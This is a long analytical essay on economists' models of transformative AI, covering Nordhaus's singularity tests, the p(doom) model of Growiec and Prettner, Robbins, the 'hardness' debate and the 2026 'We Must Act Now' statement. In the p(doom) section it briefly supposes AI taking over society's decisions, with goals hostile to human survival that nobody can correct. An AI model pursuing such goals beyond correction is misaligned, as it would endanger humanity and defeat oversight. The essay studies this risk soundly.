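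Kulveit also multiplied probabilities, as one can with the steps in Hanson's scenario. If a conclusion needs ten independent assumptions to be right, and each has a 60 percent chance, the conclusion has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding. Here too the assumptions aren't fully independent, and the result may survive if one of them fails. One reply to Kulveit was that having some AI consumers wouldn't obviously change a forecast of explosive growth or of a fall in workers' share of income.

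That reply works better for some assumptions than for others. Preferences matter even for growth, because the elasticity of substitution depends partly on what people want. Jones and Tonetti suggest that kindergarten teaching and professional sport may remain human work for decades, and full automation in Trammell and Patel requires people to accept a machine's version of everything. If AI can change people's tastes, it can also change the elasticity.

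Conclusions about inequality and tax depend most on property being secure. Trammell and Patel discuss whether democracy would survive once employers no longer need workers. They suggest that ordinary people could keep some power by threatening destruction, such as the release of a virus. This is the weakest part of their essay, since a state with robot soldiers and advanced surveillance might find it easier to disarm people than to bargain with them.

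Economists have also begun to drop some of these assumptions. In September 2025 the NBER held a conference on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The organisers, Agrawal and colleagues, told the authors to assume that such AI exists and work out what follows. Among the sixteen papers, Hadfield and Koh treat AI systems as buyers and sellers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI could overcome Hayek's objection to central planning by collecting knowledge now scattered among millions of people. The papers state their assumptions, which answers part of Kulveit's complaint, but they don't show which assumptions will hold.

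Trammell raised a separate problem in his interview with Epoch AI: output may not be a meaningful quantity over such long periods. He imagined an economy that produces only horses. Doubling the horses doubles its measured output, so output can rise without limit, but no number of horses would give anyone the life of a middle-class American today. Forecasts that income will become infinite, or even fifty times as high, may therefore describe an index more than a standard of living. He advised against extrapolating simple growth models too far beyond the data, which economists want to do when they study AI.

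### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus suggested a way to make some progress without waiting a century. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated in 2015, he proposed six signs that an economy is approaching explosive growth, which he called a singularity. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

AI has improved a lot since then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses American data to follow three of Nordhaus's six signs and others of its own. The table gives its readings for July 2026.

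| Nordhaus's sign | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines easily replace workers | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity grows faster | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Rising, on its earlier trend |
| Capital grows faster than output | Not tracked, because the expected direction is disputed |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Rising |
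| More productivity growth is missing from official statistics | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |

Of the tracker's twelve indicators, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The Stanford group saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Even the strong evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an indicator gets that rating if it is higher than 95 percent of the values expected had it stayed around its 2010 level. Capital's share of income was already rising before modern AI, and it meets that threshold merely by continuing to rise.

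The models also disagree about what the tests should show. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approached. The Stanford group thinks that each machine would eventually produce more, so output would grow faster than capital. And nobody can yet promptly and reliably measure how easily machines replace other inputs, which Nordhaus considered the most important sign.

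Some economists see a larger effect of AI in the recent data. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, noted that output in the information technology industries had risen while employment in them fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth (Fortune, 2026). That may be true of those industries, but AI has not yet raised productivity growth in the whole economy, which the tracker measures.

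Investors are betting on a much larger effect. The five biggest data-centre companies spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the estimate for 2026 is $755 billion, according to the Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. It describes a model that treats this spending as a sign of what the companies expect. In that model, average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent a year. Like the price of a long lease, the spending shows what some well-informed buyers believe about the future, but they may be wrong.

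In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth stays near its usual rate for decades before it explodes, so steady growth would not disprove models that predict an explosion.

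## Whether the question belongs to other disciplines

Most economists who model advanced AI assume that people survive to enjoy the growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business dropped that assumption. They weighed the growth AI might bring against p(doom), the chance that AI ends humanity. Several journals rejected the paper, and the reasons they gave bear on whether economists should work on such questions.

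### A paper that journals turned away

Growiec and Prettner build p(doom) from four probabilities. They write p₁ for the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within a given period, and p₂ for the chance that it then takes over society's main decisions. If it does, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human survival from the start, and p₄ is the chance that good goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. So

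p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. It is 20 percent if the AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are both 30 percent, and p₄ is 50 percent. The results are almost the same, but in the first case the AI has an even chance of never arriving, in which case growth continues much as before.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert who had estimated the four probabilities separately, so they called their own figures rough guesses. Experts' estimates of p(doom) itself run from zero to almost 100 percent. The two economists therefore made no forecast and instead asked how much risk of extinction a government acting for everyone should accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much it should pay to remove the risk.

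The answer depends heavily on η in the Ramsey rule, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. A simplified, one-off gamble between greater wealth and extinction shows why. Let C be consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps people alive, and count extinction as zero welfare. If η is 2, welfare is 1 − 1/C, so people living at ten times the minimum have a welfare of 0.9, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 1. They should refuse unlimited wealth if it comes with more than a 10 percent chance of extinction. If η is 1, welfare is the logarithm of C, which has no ceiling. Making the same people a thousand times richer would quadruple their welfare, so on this reasoning they should accept up to a 75 percent chance of extinction.

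Growiec and Prettner think values above 1 are realistic. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, and that if nobody can remove the risk, it may be better not to build such AI. They also warn that applying this kind of formula to extinction is "uncharted territory".

Growiec said in late 2025 that journals had rejected the paper seven times without sending it to referees. One of them, *Futures*, which is devoted to the study of the future, replied that the topic was outside its scope. Another journal sent the paper to referees, who recommended rejection. One objected that the probabilities were highly subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec answered that they were deliberately subjective, because there are no past cases of a superhuman AI wiping out humanity from which to estimate them. He added that the main argument didn't depend on any particular probability.

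Growiec is right about the direction of the result but not about its size. For people at ten times the minimum, as before, with η at 2 and no growth, removing a 20 percent risk of extinction would be worth 64 percent of their consumption every year. Removing a 1 percent risk would be worth 8 percent, and removing a 0.01 percent risk 0.09 percent. Even the last figure comes to tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, surely more than anyone spends on AI safety research. But the model doesn't show whether spending that much would remove the risk, which depends on engineering.

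Growiec now lists the paper as an article in *Economic Modelling* (2026), and Growiec and Prettner posted its replication files in May. A journal had already published Growiec's earlier article on the same subject, *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024). Journals were therefore reluctant to publish on the topic but did not refuse it altogether. Growiec's account of the rejections is weak evidence of prejudice against the subject, because repeated rejection is common in economics and the account gives few of the editors' reasons.

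### What Robbins left out of economics

The idea that such questions lie outside economics goes back at least to the British economist Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people behave when they have various ends and scarce means "which have alternative uses". Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay*, notes that people often credit him with what is still the most widely used definition of economics.

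Robbins explained the difference between technical and economic problems with Robinson Crusoe and a limited stock of wood. If Crusoe wants the wood only for a fire, his problem is how to build a good fire, which is technical. If he also wants a fence, he has to decide how much wood to use for each, which is an economic problem. The economist takes as given that Crusoe wants both and knows how to build them, and works out what follows.

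On this view, economics can explain how a change in tastes or techniques affects prices and production, but it can't predict the change itself. In his second edition, in 1935, Robbins asked what kind of economic analysis could have predicted the inventions that led to the railway or the petrol engine. He applied the same argument to births. If the influences of the 1930s lasted a few thousand years, Europe's population would fall to a few hundred thousand, but he thought economists could say little about whether new faiths or new ideas of duty would reverse the decline. Birth rates rose sharply within about a decade.

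The limits Robbins set for economics rule out most unconditional forecasts of the distant future, because wants, techniques and laws will all change over a century. He was less cautious about the progress of economics itself. In 1932 he thought "a complete solution of the riddle of depressions" within a few years was not improbable, but economists have not yet found one.

Economists now study some of what Robbins left to other disciplines. Growth theories now assume that people invent more when it pays, so economists can study what speeds invention up or slows it down. Robbins himself had noticed the difficulty that firms pay for research to change techniques and for advertising to change tastes. But a theory of how much people invent still doesn't predict what they will invent, which matters a great deal for AI.

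The strongest reason to leave the distant future to other disciplines is that they hold much of the evidence. Neuroscientists know more than economists about whether anyone can copy a brain. A historian collected most of the death rates used in the study of colonial institutions. Philosophers have long argued over whether the discount rate is a matter of ethics. An economist who combines such material without data of her own is making an informed guess, and a reader may reasonably prefer the guess of someone who knows the material better.

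Robbins did not draw that conclusion. In a footnote he wrote that he was asking for "more accuracy in mode of statement, not over-austerity in speculative range". He thought economists might even have an advantage over others in speculating about changes outside their science, as long as they said when they were doing it. In his 1935 preface he complained that critics thought he wanted economists to stay within their subject, and remarked that an economist who is only an economist is usually "a pretty poor fish". According to Colander's *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, he placed policy advice, which requires value judgments, in a separate branch of economics called political economy.

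So the best-known authority for the narrow view supports a milder one, that an economist may write about the year 2200 but should mark which sentences come from economics. Growiec and Prettner largely do this when they label their probabilities as guesses. They do it less well when they conclude that there is an "alarming underinvestment" in safety, because that claim about the world depends on some of those guesses being roughly right.

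### Hardness

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Ilan Noy, of Victoria University of Wellington, and Shakked Noy, then at MIT, argue that economists' own standards are the real obstacle to their research on the very long-term future. They note that academic economists contribute so little to this research although many are interested in it.

They describe three sets of norms. Norms of typology sort nearly every paper into theory, an estimate of a causal effect, or a structural model, which combines a theory with estimated numbers. Norms of exclusion rule out evidence such as interviews, case studies and Delphi surveys (rounds of expert questionnaires) as the main basis of a paper. Norms of omission allow work such as books, policy research and articles in other disciplines' journals, but give it little credit.

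Suppose a young economist wants to study one of Noy and Noy's examples, the most plausible paths for economic growth over the rest of this century. Her project wouldn't prove a theorem or measure the effect of one cause. If she interviews engineers about which technologies are likely, a leading economics journal won't accept the interviews as her main evidence. If she writes a book instead, it will do much less to help her get a permanent post than one article in any of the five most prestigious journals. With these obstacles, she will probably study something else.

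Noy and Noy trace all three sets of norms to what George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate in economics, called hardness in 2020, a preference for precise, formal and causally identified research over softer evidence. Akerlof argued that economists give hardness too much weight compared with importance, so they neglect large questions that hard methods can't answer.

Noy and Noy cite a 2021 survey by Peter Andre and Armin Falk in which a majority of economists wanted more interdisciplinary and risky research, and more work on important questions even if the causal evidence was weaker. This is puzzling because the people who dislike the norms also referee the papers. Noy and Noy argue that a few American departments supply most of the editors of the top journals, so opinion in the rest of the profession has little effect. Another possibility is that it is easier to favor risky research in general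 than to approve a particular risky paper. Economists usually trust what people choose over what they say they want, and by that standard the survey is weaker evidence of their views than their decisions as referees.

### Whether economists would add anything

Even if Noy and Noy are right about journals, economists might not do good work on the distant future under looser rules. Noy and Noy consider this objection themselves, asking why other social scientists, who are used to qualitative and historical evidence, shouldn't do the work instead.

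They answer that economists have tools other disciplines mostly lack, including ways to analyse how many people's choices fit together, theories of market failure, and methods for designing rules and incentives. These tools can help explain why countries spend too little on preventing catastrophes, since each pays the whole cost of its efforts but gets only part of the benefit. They can also explain why private AI companies may race faster than is good for anyone. Noy and Noy add that economists are less left-wing than other social scientists, so their blind spots may differ.

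This is a good list, but nearly everything on it is a hard method. Noy and Noy also say that economists already do well on theories of saving, discounting and catastrophic risk, and that journals properly reward this work. So their best examples of what economists can offer the long term come from the part of economics where strict standards work well. They have much less evidence that economists would be good at case studies or interviews. The principle of comparative advantage suggests that sociologists should do the interviews and economists should do the theory.

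Noy and Noy reject that division of labour as naive, because they think the qualitative work must be done with the economic ideas in mind. Hanson complains that economists neglect technology, and Kulveit that they overlook their own assumptions. Both complaints support Noy and Noy's view, and both are reasons for people to work together rather than for economists to withdraw.

The paper on p(doom) is a useful test case. An AI researcher would know that goals can be wrong from the start or go wrong later, and that these are separate dangers. She would be less likely to see that the case for accepting the risk changes completely depending on whether η is above or below 1. That finding is a contribution from economics, although it does not narrow the estimates of the danger.

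Noy and Noy also overstate how closed economics is to research on the long term. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the five top journals, published both the study of 999-year leases and Bilal and Känzig's study of warming. The economists who projected incomes to 2300 relied on interviews with other economists, the kind of evidence that Noy and Noy say the profession refuses to use. Editors evidently accept work on long horizons when an author finds present or past data that bear on them. Noy and Noy found the greatest barriers in research on AI that could replace all human workers, for which no such data exist.

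Those barriers have come down somewhat since 2022, when Noy and Noy wrote that such work had not reached the leading journals and seemed unlikely to soon. Charles Jones has since published an article on AI and extinction risk in a leading economics journal, and the NBER has held its conference on transformative AI. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine large problems for economists to work on, including growth and the distribution of income, but also safety risks, human well-being and who holds decision-making power.

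### The case for strict standards

Noy and Noy accept that hardness has benefits, since economists are slower than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause. They also make a serious argument against insisting on it everywhere. A strict reader ignores evidence that fails the test. But any observation that is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false should raise our confidence in the claim a little, which is useful when there is hardly any evidence.

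Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then find three weak pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. If the pieces are independent, the odds rise from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. If all three repeat the same mistake, they count as one piece, and the probability is 67 percent. Weak evidence is valuable, but we need to know how weak it is and whether its errors overlap.

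Even with statistics, economists have often overestimated how much independent evidence they had. Many persistence studies and the retracted climate study counted neighbouring places as separate evidence, and critics caught the error by applying stricter standards to the published numbers. Critics have less to recalculate in an interview or a historical judgment. But strict referees had accepted the persistence studies despite the error.

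Another worry is that if a journal prints a probability of extinction, newspapers and ministers may treat it as a measurement, even if the authors call it a guess. Pindyck had the same worry about climate models. But Growiec argues that if journals refuse to publish such work, the debate will take place in blog posts and videos, without peer review. He has also written, in a forum comment, that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors avoid risk. He is not neutral, but if he is right, the journals' strictness is partly a preference for the familiar.

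A journal could meet most of these concerns by asking authors to show how much their conclusions change with each guess. The referee who called the probabilities subjective was correct. That would strongly justify rejecting a paper that presented one set of them as a forecast, but alone it is a poor reason to reject a model used to work out what follows from them.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They included Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, as well as the historian Niall Ferguson and several technology executives.

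The statement, only a few sentences long, says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions the risk that many people lose their jobs and the chance of large gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

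The statement is a very weak claim about the future, because it gives no growth rate or probability, and a sentence about what may happen can't turn out false. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the short, vague wording. That would explain how Daron Acemoglu could sign it two years after he published a very low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Signing it is consistent with that estimate, which covered only the AI of 2024, and he signed because he wants companies to redirect AI away from replacing workers.

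The organisers acknowledged how little they know. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, said "we are driving in the fog". Erik Brynjolfsson said that AI's abilities were advancing far faster than economists' understanding of the consequences. UVA Darden (2026), the University of Virginia's business school, where co-organiser Anton Korinek is a professor, called the statement one contribution to an unsettled debate about the pace, scale and consequences of the change.

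Economists disagree even about how to measure what AI is doing now. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed a job is to AI. Some use records of what workers do with chatbots, and others use judgments about what AI could do in theory. The measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

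The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Korinek answers that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

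Both sides accept that the future is uncertain but draw opposite conclusions. Which side is right depends on whether mistakes from acting early are easier to undo than mistakes from acting late. Economists have tools for comparing these mistakes, and Growiec and Prettner's model is one attempt to do so. But they need historians to supply cases, engineers to estimate the likely speed of change, and political scientists to give some idea of what governments can do well. The statement mentions only economists, policymakers and technology leaders, which is odd if the aim is to build institutions.

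### Economists in the IPCC

The longest-running attempt to divide this kind of work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of warming and how people can adapt, and Working Group III how to reduce emissions. Economists have an obvious part in the second and third.

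According to Noy and Noy, economics now plays a smaller part in the IPCC's reports. Economists contributed mainly integrated assessment models to Working Group II, and mainly estimates of the social cost of carbon and designs for carbon taxes and permit markets to Working Group III. The estimated costs angered many researchers in other disciplines, who thought them far too low. Noy and Noy write that this marginalised economics in the literature on reducing emissions.

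Noy and Noy blame the low figures on a preference for hard methods, arguing that the modellers wanted a simple formula and left out catastrophes that had no data. That is plausible for the early versions of DICE. But Bilal and Känzig also used hard methods and reached a very high estimate, so such methods don't always produce low figures. Other researchers' anger doesn't show that the economists were wrong, either.

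Carbon taxes are a better example of what goes wrong when a discipline works alone. Economists treat emissions as a cost that polluters impose on others, and nearly all of them think a tax is the best remedy. In 2016, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Jonas Nycander went further and judged that a carbon tax was politically feasible. Noy and Noy say the evidence overwhelmingly contradicted that judgment. This is a slight exaggeration, since Europe's permit market has made many firms pay substantial prices for their emissions, but few governments have adopted a tax as high as economists recommend. Economic theory can show that a tax would cut emissions cheaply, but people who study voters are better placed to judge whether the public will accept one.

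The project that priced carbon using incomes to 2300 handled a similar problem better, by letting demographers correct its population forecast. They could correct it because it included births per woman, which they study. Outsiders would find the damage constant α in DICE much harder to check, because it combines every kind of damage in one number.
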